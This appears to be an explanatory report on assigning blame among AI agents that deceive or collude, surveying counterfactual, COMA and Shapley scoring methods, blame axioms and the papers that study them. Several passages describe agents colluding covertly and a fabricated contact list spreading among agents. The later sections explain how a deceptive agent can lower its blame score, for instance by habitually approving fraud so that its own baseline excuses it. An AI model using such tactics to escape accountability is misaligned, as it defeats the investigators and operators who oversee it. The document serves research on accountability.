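# Threat attribution in decentralised multi-agent AI: assigning blame when agents deceive, collude or change sides

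## What does it mean to attribute a threat among many AI agents?

Threat attribution means establishing which AI agents in a group caused a harm, for whom they acted, and which agents had no part in it. The last part matters because a method that always identifies a culprit will eventually identify an innocent agent as one.

Companies now build AI agents by putting a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a browser or a payment system, observe the result and repeat. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They also count running copies separately, so ten copies of one model, each with its own context, are ten agents. Agents form a multi-agent system once one of them can affect what another does or knows. It can do so through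 a message or through a file that it writes and the other reads, so an agent can influence others without addressing them.

An agent normally acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents that coordinate form a coalition, and they collude when they coordinate secretly against the interests of others.

Suppose a payment system has three reviewer agents, R1, R2 and R3, and sends a payment if at least two of them approve it. All three approve a fraudulent payment, and it goes out. Somebody then has to work out what each reviewer should be held responsible for.

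Much of the mathematics that might help comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. R1's policy, for example, takes in an invoice and its paperwork and returns "approve" or "refuse". A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For instance, if R1 and R2 had both refused, the payment would not have gone out.

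### Detection, repair and attribution

An operator can detect that an attack is under way without being able to identify who is responsible. Reid and colleagues describe an online marketplace where seller agents learn to follow each other's price rises without exchanging messages. An operator who watches prices across the whole marketplace can see them rise together. Showing afterwards that particular agents colluded is much harder, because there are no messages to use as evidence.

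Some detection methods test for coordination in the group as a whole. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025, since expanded), a survey and research agenda, discusses a benchmark called NARCBench and accompanying methods that combine signs of deception from the internal activations of each agent's model to detect such coordination. Even if such a method worked perfectly, the operator would still have to find out which agents began the scheme and which merely went along with it. Attribution is also limited by detection, since nobody investigates an attack that nobody has noticed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think that some coordination may look just like harmless interaction, even to an observer who sees every message.

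Repairing a failed task is also different from attributing a threat. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, an office chatbot passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, leaving out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes its usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and books the contractor a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with compulsory fields would fix this without anyone having to decide whether the chatbot or the booking agent was to blame. Neither agent had a reason to hide what it did.

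Failure attribution is researchers' term for finding the agent and the step that made a task fail. Its tools are also useful for threats, but developers mostly use it to debug systems they own. The findings of threat attribution have to hold up against a party who disputes them and who may have written part of the evidence.

### What decentralisation removes

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share, which shows what an investigator loses as shared governance decreases. Where one organisation runs every agent, it can give each an identifier, make each keep a log, and read all the logs. Attribution there is laborious, because the record of what happened is scattered across the contexts of many agents, but Reid and colleagues consider it tractable.

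Once several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, there is no longer a single owner or a complete log. Each organisation records its own agents' actions, and unless the participants have built a way to join these records, the trail breaks wherever one organisation's agent hands over to another's. Common rules can fix this by requiring a shared identity system and a shared log that shows any tampering.

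The open internet has no body to make such rules. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to the agents it hosts, but an agent that someone runs on their own machine has no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel it to carry an identity. An agent can cheat a counterpart and later present itself as a different agent. Investigators must therefore establish the list of members, which an investigator inside one company can take for granted. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per known principal.

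The least obvious loss is an agreed goal against which to judge failures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures among agents by what the agents are trying to do. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal, conflict arises between agents whose goals differ, and collusion is cooperation in a setting, such as a market, where we don't want agents to cooperate. When agents share a goal, everyone can at least agree on what went wrong. When sellers collude, the price rise that hurts buyers is a success for the sellers, so someone has to decide whose loss counts before anyone can divide the blame. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that in a large network it can be unclear which agents are insiders and which are outsiders, and therefore which coalitions to suspect.

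Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents to one another. But a company's agent can end up in such a network without the company deciding to join one. If a customer sends a personal agent to a help desk that the company designed for people, the company's agent is now dealing with one that the company does not control.

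### Who caused it, who authorised it, who did wrong

"Who did it?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Reid and colleagues separate two of them. Causal attribution identifies which agent brought about the outcome. Principal attribution identifies who authorised that agent's action, and it can fail even when the agent's role is certain. The agent may have acted through an account that several principals share, or it may serve many people and keep no record of whose task it was doing. The organisation may also never have linked the agent's identifier to an accountable person. Within one organisation, these are administrative gaps that existing identity-management standards can close.

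The third question is who did wrong. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harms in systems of autonomous agents, states, "Causation alone is not culpability." It assesses every party on the four elements of negligence law: whether the party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether its conduct was a cause, and what the harm was. A party that neglected its duty but had no effect on the outcome is found in breach and exonerated for the outcome, a result that a method able to name only one culprit cannot express. The verdict is meant as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, and does not itself apportion legal liability.

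A purchase that Reid and colleagues describe shows how much the three answers can differ. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. The buying agent and the seller's agent both helped to cause the purchase. The buying agent's principal is easy to name, but it had withdrawn permission to spend that much before the deal closed. Reid and colleagues trace the fault to an error in how the company had set up its permission system.

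The same separation applies to the three reviewers. Suppose R3 examined every required document but failed to detect a good forgery, while R2 approved without opening the file. Only R2 breached a duty. Yet the two approvals may look identical in the log, and a causal analysis that starts from the approvals gives no grounds for treating them differently.

It is also possible that no agent is at fault. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list causes outside the agents: conditions that have changed since training, accumulated shortcuts in the code, unsafe design, or software that someone compromised before it was installed. If an attacker had altered the program that displays invoices to all three reviewers, investigators who examined only the reviewers would blame some of the victims.

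### Three ways to lose the cause

Reid and colleagues name three ways causal attribution fails. The simplest is an incomplete or fragmented record, which they call a failure of traceability. If R2's operator had kept only R2's decisions, and not the documents they were based on, nobody could later tell the careless approval from the careful one.

In the next, which they call classification, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. They give no worked case there, but an episode they recount elsewhere, as an example of false beliefs spreading, fits well. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025 while helping to organise an event. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that came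 across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The sequence of events is clear enough, but one can make a case that the decisive step was o3's invention, Sonnet's file, which seemed to confirm the invention, or the other agents' refusal to accept correction.

The remaining mechanism is diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions interact to cause harm and no single step is decisive. Reid and colleagues imagine a market, such as insurance, in which many AI agents shop for their users. When one seller lowers its price slightly, the agents all switch to it at once. The surge leads the seller to raise its price, the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. The market becomes unstable even though every agent shopped sensibly. According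 to Reid and colleagues, one can attribute such a harm only to the participating agents as a set, which leaves open who should pay for it.

They think better record-keeping would address the other two mechanisms, the incomplete record and the hard-to-identify step. That must be right for the first, but it seems too hopeful for the second, which they define as a case where the record is already complete. More could still be logged, and they recommend recording what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. That would help with the contact list by showing what Sonnet took o3's request to mean. But an investigator would still need an account of what makes a step decisive, which a log can't provide.

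### Why credit assignment does not carry over

Reinforcement learning seems to offer a way to divide blame among agents. When a team of agents learns together, the team often receives a single reward, and the training algorithm has to work out how much each agent contributed, a problem called credit assignment. Typically the algorithm compares the actual outcome with a baseline, the outcome expected if the agent had acted differently, and credits the agent with the difference. The Shapley value, from game theory, extends this idea by measuring what an agent adds to each of the groups it could join. One might hope to assign blame with the same methods by treating negative contributions as blame.

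In Section 4.5 of *Open Challenges*, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues explain that the hope is premature because these methods assume that the agents are cooperating and that the reward function is known. An attack often violates both assumptions. In a training run, the designers wrote the reward function, so they can compare a result with the baseline by subtracting one number from another. After the fraudulent payment, the payer's loss is the fraudster's gain. An investigator can choose to count only the payer's loss, but that does not show what a dishonest reviewer was pursuing or how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

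The section then describes four kinds of remedy. The weakest is correlation, in which software learns how each agent normally behaves and flags departures from that pattern. According to the section, correlation cannot establish responsibility, and an agent may behave oddly because it is under attack.

Causal models go further by specifying which agents' actions depend on which others. An analyst can then ask what would follow from changing one of those actions, and look for the smallest sets of agents that account for the harm. For the payment, the model is a single line, the rule about two approvals. Few people could write such a model for several hundred agents that communicate in free-form language.

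Language models can help by summarising huge logs, turning them into structured lists of events and suggesting how an attack might have unfolded. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues present this only as triage, a way of generating hypotheses that someone still has to test.

The last remedy is cryptographic provenance, which uses digital signatures and timestamped ledgers to establish who proposed or did what. However, a signature shows only that someone endorsed a statement, not whether the statement is true.

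Section 4.5 sets out a problem and a research programme, but it contains no experiment that tests these remedies against agents that lie. Its most serious reservation is that scoring methods and causal analysis both assume honest participation, whereas a malicious agent can disguise its contribution by sending deceptive messages or changing its strategy as it goes. The investigator's baseline, an estimate of what the agent would otherwise have done, then becomes unreliable because it is based on behaviour the agent could have staged. The remedies also require an investigator to trace identifiers back to particular agents, and many agents on the open internet have no verifiable identity.

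## How do counterfactual and Shapley methods score each agent's contribution?

Credit assignment began as a problem in training. When a team learns from one shared reward, each agent shifts its policy towards whatever it was doing when the reward was high. But the reward is the same whether an agent's action helped, duplicated a teammate's or made no difference, so an idle agent on a winning team learns to stay idle. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns of this free-riding in teams of language models. The problem is worse in larger teams, because all the agents are experimenting at once and the effect of one agent's choice is hard to separate from the effects of the others'.

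Designers can sometimes write a separate reward for each agent. According to *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), such rewards often fail to encourage an agent to make sacrifices for the team. The alternative is to keep the shared reward and work out how much each agent contributed to it.

### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed comparing what the team got with what it would have got if one agent had acted differently. For agent i, the difference reward is

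D_i = r(s, u) − r(s, u with agent i's action replaced by c_i)

Here, s is the situation, u is the joint action (what all the agents did), r is the team's reward, and c_i is a default action such as doing nothing. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any choice by agent i that raises D_i raises the team's reward by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls a reward with this property "factored". *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out that the subtraction also removes some of the noise the other agents create, because their actions appear in both terms.

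The second term describes something that never happened, so computing it usually takes a simulator that can rerun the same moment without the agent's action, once for each agent. Somebody also has to choose the default action that replaces the agent's own. For the three reviewers R1, R2 and R3, who all approved a fraudulent payment that needed two approvals, refusing looks like the natural default because they should have caught the fraud. If an analyst chose "approve" instead, because reviewers usually approve, everyone who approved would score 0 in every case, since the comparison would replace an approval with an approval.

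In this example, the default is refusal, and the reward is −1 if the fraudulent payment goes out and 0 if it doesn't. If R1's approval is replaced with a refusal, two approvals remain, the payment still goes out, and R1's score is −1 − (−1) = 0. The same holds for R2 and R3. This is a leave-one-out score, which measures how the outcome changes when one agent alone is removed or replaced. Here it assigns no blame to any of the three agents, although all of them approved the payment.

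An agent is pivotal if a change in its conduct would have changed the outcome, given what the others did. None of the reviewers is pivotal, because the harm had more causes than it needed, which is called overdetermination. Overdetermination also occurs among harmless agents. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces a wildfire simulator for studying credit. When two firefighting agents in the simulator treat the same patch of ground in the same way, neither gets credit for it.

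If R3 had refused, R1 and R2 would each be pivotal and score −1, so the scores would add up to twice the loss. Leave-one-out scores can therefore total less than the harm when agents' contributions are redundant, or more when the harm requires several contributions together.

### COMA

Foerster and colleagues designed their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients or COMA, to do without both the extra simulations and the default action. During training, a neural network called the critic receives the full state of the environment and every agent's action, and learns to predict the team's return, meaning the total reward still to come. The agents themselves act only on what they can observe, and need no critic once training ends. Agent i's score, which reinforcement learning calls its advantage, is

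A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ_b π_i(b) × Q(s, u with agent i's action changed to b)

Q(s, u) is the critic's prediction for joint action u in situation s. π_i(b) is the probability that agent i's policy picks action b in that situation, and the sum runs over all the actions open to the agent. The score is the predicted value of the actions all the agents took, minus the average predicted value over the actions agent i might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The critic takes the others' actions as input and outputs one prediction for each of agent i's own actions. With eight agents and 20 actions each, the network needs 20 outputs, compared with 25.6 billion if it had one for each joint action.

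The formula again gives 0 for the three reviewers. The payment goes out whether R1 approves or refuses, so the value is −1 either way, and the average over R1's options is also −1.

If R3 had refused, COMA and the difference reward would give different scores. Let p be the probability that R1 approves an invoice like this one. An approval leads to −1 and a refusal to 0, so COMA's baseline is −p and R1's score is −1 + p. A reviewer that approves half of such invoices scores −0.5, and one that approves 95% of them scores −0.05. The second reviewer gets almost no blame because its approval was expected.

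Foerster and colleagues prove that the baseline has no effect, on average, on the direction in which the policies change during training. An agent's baseline does not depend on the action that agent took, and the probabilities of its possible actions add up to 1, so the baseline's contributions cancel. The baseline only makes the learning signal less noisy, which is a good reason to use it for learning but doesn't make it a fair standard for blame. An agent that wanted a low score could also shape its baseline through the way it usually acts.

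In small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit was an agent with a narrow field of view, COMA won on average 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games across four scenarios. With the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline instead of the counterfactual one, the figures were 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. So the credit signal helped the agents learn. These results don't show whether the credit itself was correct. Checking that would have required rewinding the game to a chosen moment and replaying it with one action changed, which wasn't possible in StarCraft.

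### Checking a critic's credit

In Moghaddasi's simulator, FLARE, eight agents of three types (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire, and each chooses among 20 actions at every step. The program can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator, and replay the fire from there with a different action under the same random events. Moghaddasi trained COMA-style critics and compared the credit they gave each action with the credit measured by replaying that action to the end of the fire.

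The four critics did well on the usual test, with an R² of about 0.9, meaning they explained about 90% of the variation in the team's return. Yet the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than replay measured. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, much as they had before training. Moghaddasi leaves open which ranking would have been right, because even with 256 replays per action, which only one critic was given, the estimates were too noisy to settle the order.

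Chance events can change the return of a whole fire far more than one agent's choice does, so a critic can predict returns well and still be badly wrong about the small differences that make up credit. The critic is also trained only on the actions that agents took. It must extrapolate from other moments to estimate what would have followed from the other 19 actions at that moment, and these estimates can be arbitrarily wrong even if the critic fits the observed returns well.

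The errors also affected learning. Agents trained on exact difference rewards, which FLARE computes by replaying a single step, had an average burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents trained on the shared reward. Agents trained on a critic's credit did no better than those trained on the shared reward. These results come from one simulated task, though Moghaddasi cites an earlier comparison in which exact difference rewards also outperformed COMA. For an investigator, a model's accuracy in predicting outcomes is weak evidence that it assigns blame correctly.

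### The Shapley value

Better estimates would not help with the three reviewers, whose leave-one-out scores of 0 are exact. The trouble there is that the method looks at only one counterfactual per agent. Shapley's solution, which dates from 1953, is to imagine the agents joining one at a time, note what each adds on arrival, and average over every order in which they could arrive:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

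The sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i. Here v(S) is what the group achieves by itself, |S| is its size, n is the number of agents, and the exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before agent i.

For the reviewers, let v(S) be 1 if the payment goes out when only the members of S approve, and 0 otherwise. R1 adds nothing when it arrives first, because one approval is too few, or when it arrives last, because the payment already has the two it needs. It adds 1 when it arrives second, after either R2 or R3. These two cases each have weight 1/6, so R1's Shapley value is 1/3. R2 and R3 have the same value by symmetry, and the three values sum to 1, which is v when all three approve.

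*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the classic result that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to what the whole group achieved.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group receive the same score.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group scores 0.
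- Additivity: if there are two separate outcomes to account for, such as two fraudulent payments, an agent's score for both together is the sum of its scores for each.

The axioms are hard to fault as rules for dividing a profit, but symmetry is doubtful as a rule for blame. Suppose R2 approved carelessly, while R3 was careful but was fooled by a good forgery. Their approvals had the same effect on the payment, so they receive the same score. The function v includes only who approved and what followed, so averaging over groups cannot account for anything else, such as how careful each agent was.

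*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) relies on a theorem that the Shapley division is stable, meaning that no subgroup is entitled to more than it receives. The theorem requires a convex game, where an agent adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller group within it. A vote that passes with two approvals does not meet this condition, because the second approval decides the outcome and a third adds nothing.

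Shapley values and leave-one-out scores also differ in their totals. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a team of three that earns 14. The Shapley values are 5.667, 5.667 and 2.667, which add up to 14 before rounding, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 15. Each agent's leave-one-out score includes all the value it creates only jointly with others, so the total counts that value more than once. The two pivotal reviewers were each blamed for the whole loss for the same reason.

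### Shapley values in learning systems

Computing an exact Shapley value takes 2^(n−1) comparisons for each agent in a team of n, while a difference reward takes one. For a team of 20, that is more than half a million comparisons per agent. Most learning methods therefore sample some of the possible orders in which agents could join the team, or train a network to estimate what each group would have achieved.

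SQDDPG, an algorithm published by Wang and colleagues in 2020, brought the Shapley value into multi-agent reinforcement learning in this way. A successor, SHAQ, came with a proof that the value exists in such settings. These methods have to learn a value for very many groups, and both *Shapley Machine* (2025) and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggest that this may be why their training is unstable. The methods in these two papers train the scores to satisfy Shapley's axioms instead of calculating them from the formula. They are designed for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it didn't train with. They therefore don't require the usual fixed team, but they still assume that the teammates cooperate.

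Several recent methods for teams of language models score agents by removing one at a time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) deems Shapley values intractable for such teams and instead scores each worker agent by the reward of a run minus the reward of the same run with that worker masked out. The agent that plans the work receives a weighted average of its workers' scores, with negative scores counted as zero. This rule would be lenient if used to assign blame, because a planner that led every worker astray would score no worse than 0. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared Shapley-style scores with difference rewards and recommends difference rewards by default, because they took less computation and singled out decisive turns more sharply, while Shapley spread the credit across the team. It reserves Shapley for cases where fairness matters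 most and enough computing power is available, conditions that threat attribution seems to meet.

Scoring an agent by removing it also introduces an error. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one agent's message is missing, the agents downstream receive input they would seldom or never see in normal operation, and behave accordingly. The resulting score measures the effect of the agent's presence rather than the effect of what it said. Repeating the experiment does not reduce the error, and because the error varies from one point in the run to another, it distorts the comparisons between agents that an investigator cares about.

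Their alternative, C3, replays the conversation. If a team communicates only through text and the transcript contains everything the later agents read, one can go back to any message, replace it with another that the same agent might have written, and let the rest of the team continue to the end. Chen and colleagues tested this with two agents, one writing a plan and the other the solution. They measured how well each method's ranking of alternative messages agreed with a reference ranking from 16 replays per message. C3 with four replays reached a rank correlation of 0.69, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A critic that learned from the same runs reached 0.29. Together with the wildfire results, this is fair evidence that replaying a counterfactual works better than predicting it when replay is possible.

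The trace often won't record everything that affects the later agents. Chen and colleagues give no guarantee for C3 if any of this information is missing and nobody can redraw it at random from the right distribution, and they assume a system has such hidden state unless someone can show otherwise. A company that sees only its own agent's half of a negotiation therefore has no guarantee. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other method in its selection that gives counterfactual credit to single messages, and notes that C3 needs more computation as the trace gets longer and the number of messages grows.

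*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, 2026) computes Shapley-style values from one finished conversation, without replaying it, by mapping which pieces of information supported which others. In a workflow of three agents answering medical questions, the method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than an exhaustive Shapley calculation, and its ranking of the agents agreed fairly well with the exhaustive one (a Kendall correlation of 0.814). But the map is based on what the agents wrote, so the method works as long as their text is an honest record of how they reached the result.

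### From credit to blame

Most of these methods aim to help a team learn. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, had a different aim, which was to say how much each agent is to blame when a team does worse than it could have. They define the team's inefficiency as

Δ = J(π*) − J(π^b)

J is the expected return, π* is the best joint policy the team could have followed, and π^b is the one it followed. Δ_S is the improvement a group S could have achieved if its members had switched to their best conduct while everyone else acted as before. The best outcome for the three reviewers is that no fraudulent payment goes out, so Δ is 1. Δ_S is 0 for each reviewer alone, because no single reviewer could have prevented the payment, and 1 for any two of them or all three.

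A blame method turns these numbers into a score for each agent, and Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five such methods. Marginal contribution scores an agent by how much it could have improved the outcome alone, so it is a leave-one-out score with the best alternative action as the baseline. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have prevented. The Shapley value works as before, with Δ_S in place of v(S). The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages the same contributions but gives every group equal weight. Average participation, which they propose, divides what each group could have improved equally among those of its members who make a difference to at least one group, then averages over all the groups.

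The first two columns of figures below come from applying the five formulas to the reviewers. The other columns show which general properties Triantafyllou and colleagues established for each method.

| Method | Blame per reviewer | Total (the loss is 1) | Total never exceeds the loss | Total always equals the loss | Better conduct never raises an agent's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | no | no | yes |
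| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 3/2 | no | no | no |
| Average participation | 4/21 | 4/7 | yes | in a weaker form | in a weaker form |

For the same payment and the same facts, the methods thus assign anything from no blame to one and a half times the loss. Max-efficient rationality assigns none because it holds that nobody should be blamed for more of the loss than they could have prevented. This principle is close to a common defence, "it would have happened anyway". Each of the three reviewers can truthfully say this, so none of them is blamed. Theories of actual causation address the same problem with a different score, the degree of responsibility.

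### Why no method has every property

A better formula could not fill every gap in the table, because Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no blame method can be efficient, symmetric, invariant and performance-monotonic at once. An efficient method assigns blame that adds up to Δ, and a symmetric method gives equal blame to agents with equal contributions. An invariant method gives no blame to an agent that makes no difference to any group. A performance-monotonic method never gives an agent more blame for switching to a policy that serves the team equally well or better while the other agents keep their policies.

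The proof needs only two agents and one round. Each agent picks 0, 1 or 2. If both pick 0, the team earns nothing. If either picks 1, the team earns 0.9. If at least one picks 2 and neither picks 1, the team earns 2. Agent 2 always picks 0.

Suppose first that agent 1 also picks 0. The team earns nothing, which is 2 short of the best result. Either agent could have closed the gap alone by picking 2, so by symmetry they share the blame equally. By efficiency their shares must sum to 2, so each gets 1.

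Suppose agent 1 picks 1 instead. The team earns 0.9 and falls short by 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer improve the result, because every pair containing a 1 earns the same, and if agent 1 picked 2, agent 2's choice of 0 would already be good enough. Agent 2 therefore gets no blame by invariance, and agent 1 gets the entire 1.1 by efficiency. Agent 1's switch makes the team better off but raises agent 1's blame from 1 to 1.1.

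Agent 1 improved the result but took away agent 2's chance to improve it further. A method that divides the whole shortfall must therefore assign the remainder to agent 1. The resulting score favours agent 1 choosing 0, which earns the team nothing, over 1, which earns 0.9. One could argue that the blame is still right, since agent 1 is now the only obstacle and could escape all blame by picking 2. The Shapley value keeps efficiency but gives up performance monotonicity, marginal contribution does the reverse, and average participation satisfies weaker versions of both.

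### Two experiments

Triantafyllou and colleagues checked how much this matters in two small simulations. In the first, two agents share control of one figure that crosses a grid of 64 cells, some of which carry heavy penalties. Agent A1 steers and makes mistakes. Agent A2 can override A1, but each override incurs a small penalty. A2 plans its overrides using a model of how often A1 errs, and the researchers varied that model's accuracy. A2 serves the team best when the model is correct, so a method that rewards good conduct should give A2 the least blame then. Marginal contribution and average participation met this standard. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical when there are only two agents, gave A2 less blame for planning with a wrong model than with the right one.

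The second simulation varied how much the agents needed to coordinate. Four agents move through a graph with an upper and a lower level. At each step, the team gains a point if enough agents choose the lower level and loses one otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. In the easiest setting, a single agent could have satisfied the rule, so marginal contribution blames each of the four for the whole loss. Once the rule requires at least two agents, no agent could have changed the result alone, so marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality both drop to 0. When two agents are needed, the Banzhaf index assigns more blame than the total loss. The Shapley value assigns exactly the whole loss in every setting. Average participation never assigns more than the loss, but it assigns less of it as the need for coordination rises, and investigators would most want the whole loss assigned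 when the harm is coordinated.

### When nobody knows how the agents behave

The formulas so far apply when each agent's policy is known. Investigators would usually have to estimate it from past behaviour, and an error could lead them to blame an innocent agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a requirement called Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". A method is Blackstone-consistent if uncertainty about policies never gives an agent more blame than it would receive if the policies were known.

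To meet the requirement, the investigator considers every policy consistent with the evidence. For each agent separately, the method computes the Shapley value under each of these policies and keeps the lowest. Suppose the record shows that R1 and R2 approved the payment, but R3's decision is missing. If R3 approved, each reviewer's share is 1/3. If R3 refused, R1 and R2 each have a share of 1/2 and R3 has 0. The lowest values are therefore 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which avoids falsely blaming R3 but leaves a third of the loss unassigned.

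In the two simulations, treating the best single estimate of the policies as true typically over-blamed an agent, and more so as uncertainty grew. An intermediate approach kept total blame within the true loss but could still over-blame an individual agent. The Blackstone-consistent version never over-blamed anyone, but it left more of the loss unassigned as uncertainty grew. It also took about 92 seconds to compute for the four-agent graph, compared with two for the ordinary Shapley value. That is manageable for four agents but would probably become a problem with hundreds. Under marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality, blame fell to zero even when the uncertainty was small.

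Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assigning too little blame is also harmful, since agents that escape penalties have less reason to behave. They also concede that their approach judges conduct only by its results, and give an example where this looks wrong. Two drivers, both below the speed limit, collide at a crossing. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other would probably have avoided it by speeding. Judged by results alone, the second driver is more to blame, even though the first broke the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining such scores with an assessment of who violated which rule, but do not offer such an assessment themselves.

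### The assumptions behind the scores

Apart from the work on ad hoc teams, the methods share four assumptions.

1. The agents have one reward in common, and whoever scores them knows what it is. Every formula subtracts one value of that reward from another. The 2021 blame scores also need the best joint policy, and therefore the rules of the environment. Where a fraud costs one party what it earns another, each party would compute a different Δ.

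2. The agents' policies are known, or someone can estimate them. COMA averages over what an agent might have done, and Δ_S depends on how the rest of the team would have carried on. The Blackstone rule tolerates uncertainty, but its protection holds only if the true policies are among the candidates.

3. The set of agents is fixed, and each one is separate from the rest. The number of agents enters the Shapley weights directly, so one agent under two names, or two agents that act as one, can change everybody's share.

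4. No agent acts in order to change its score. The formulas take conduct as a fact to be measured. But the two-agent proof already contains an agent that can lower its blame from 1.1 to 1 by doing worse, and a reviewer can shrink its COMA score simply by approving nearly everything before the fraud arrives.

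## Can these scores be trusted when agents deceive?

Counterfactual scores depend on what would have happened without an agent, and even when all the agents are honest, there are several ways to define "without". An investigator could delete the agent, replace it with another model, or ask a language model to imagine the agent absent. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these options can produce different scores and rank the same agents differently.

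Attribution can be defined as a game that depends on three choices: the intervention (what the investigator does to an agent), the coalition weights (how much each combination of altered agents counts) and the metric (which result to measure). Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ only in the coalition weights. Two investigators who make different choices are asking different questions, so they can disagree without either being mistaken.

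This can change who gets the blame. Suppose reviewers R1, R2 and R3 all approve a fraudulent payment. The payment needs two approvals, but the software waits for three votes before it sends anything. If the investigator deletes R1, the third vote never arrives and the payment isn't sent, so R1 appears responsible for the whole loss. The same is true of R2 and R3. If the investigator instead replaces R1 with a reviewer that refuses, the payment still has two approvals and goes out, so R1 scores 0, as before.

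### Real and imagined removal

Lu and colleagues tested whether a language model's prediction can replace a rerun. One of their benchmarks was PlanCraft, a set of item-making tasks based on Minecraft. They gave these tasks to teams of five agents with different roles. In some teams, the agents worked alone or talked as equals. In centralised teams, an additional agent called the orchestrator assigned the work and put together the final answer. The researchers reran the tasks with every possible combination of agents removed. They also asked another language model, the judge, to predict the results without running anything.

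The judge's prediction was wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because it expected success where the team failed. A judge with this bias underestimates what the missing agents contributed. In centralised teams, all four judge models had a negative R², which means that guessing the average result every time would have been more accurate. Stronger judges were no more reliable. GPT-5.4 had a lower R² than the smaller GPT-5-mini in every type of team, and standard techniques for improving a judge's answers did not consistently help.

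In centralised teams, the judges still ranked the combinations roughly correctly, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.80. When the workers could also talk to one another, the correlations fell to between −0.08 and 0.14. Imagined removal used less than a fifth as much text processing as real removal, so investigators will be tempted to use it, especially if they cannot rerun another company's agent.

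Different real interventions also produce different scores. In centralised teams, removing agents concentrated the scores on those the team could not function without, while giving agents a different model spread the scores much more evenly. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role, leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, but Shapley values reflected what those agents contributed in smaller groups.

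The choice of metric can matter just as much. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind one agent at a time in a medical team. Ranking the agents by their effect on diagnostic accuracy gave almost the reverse order of ranking them by their effect on ethical reasoning. A party to a dispute could therefore choose the metric that favours it and still calculate the scores correctly.

### When an agent's habits set the baseline

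None of these agents had a reason to mislead an investigator. An agent that did could manipulate the comparison used to score it. COMA is especially vulnerable because its baseline comes from the agent's own usual behaviour.

Take again the case where R1 is pivotal because R2 approved the fraudulent payment and R3 refused it. If the harm costs 10 and R1 approves such payments with probability p, its score is

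A_1 = −10 − (−10p) = −10(1 − p)

A careful reviewer that approves one such payment in a hundred scores −9.9 for that mistake. The reviewer that always helps the fraudster has p = 1 and gets no blame, because it is judged against its own usual behaviour.

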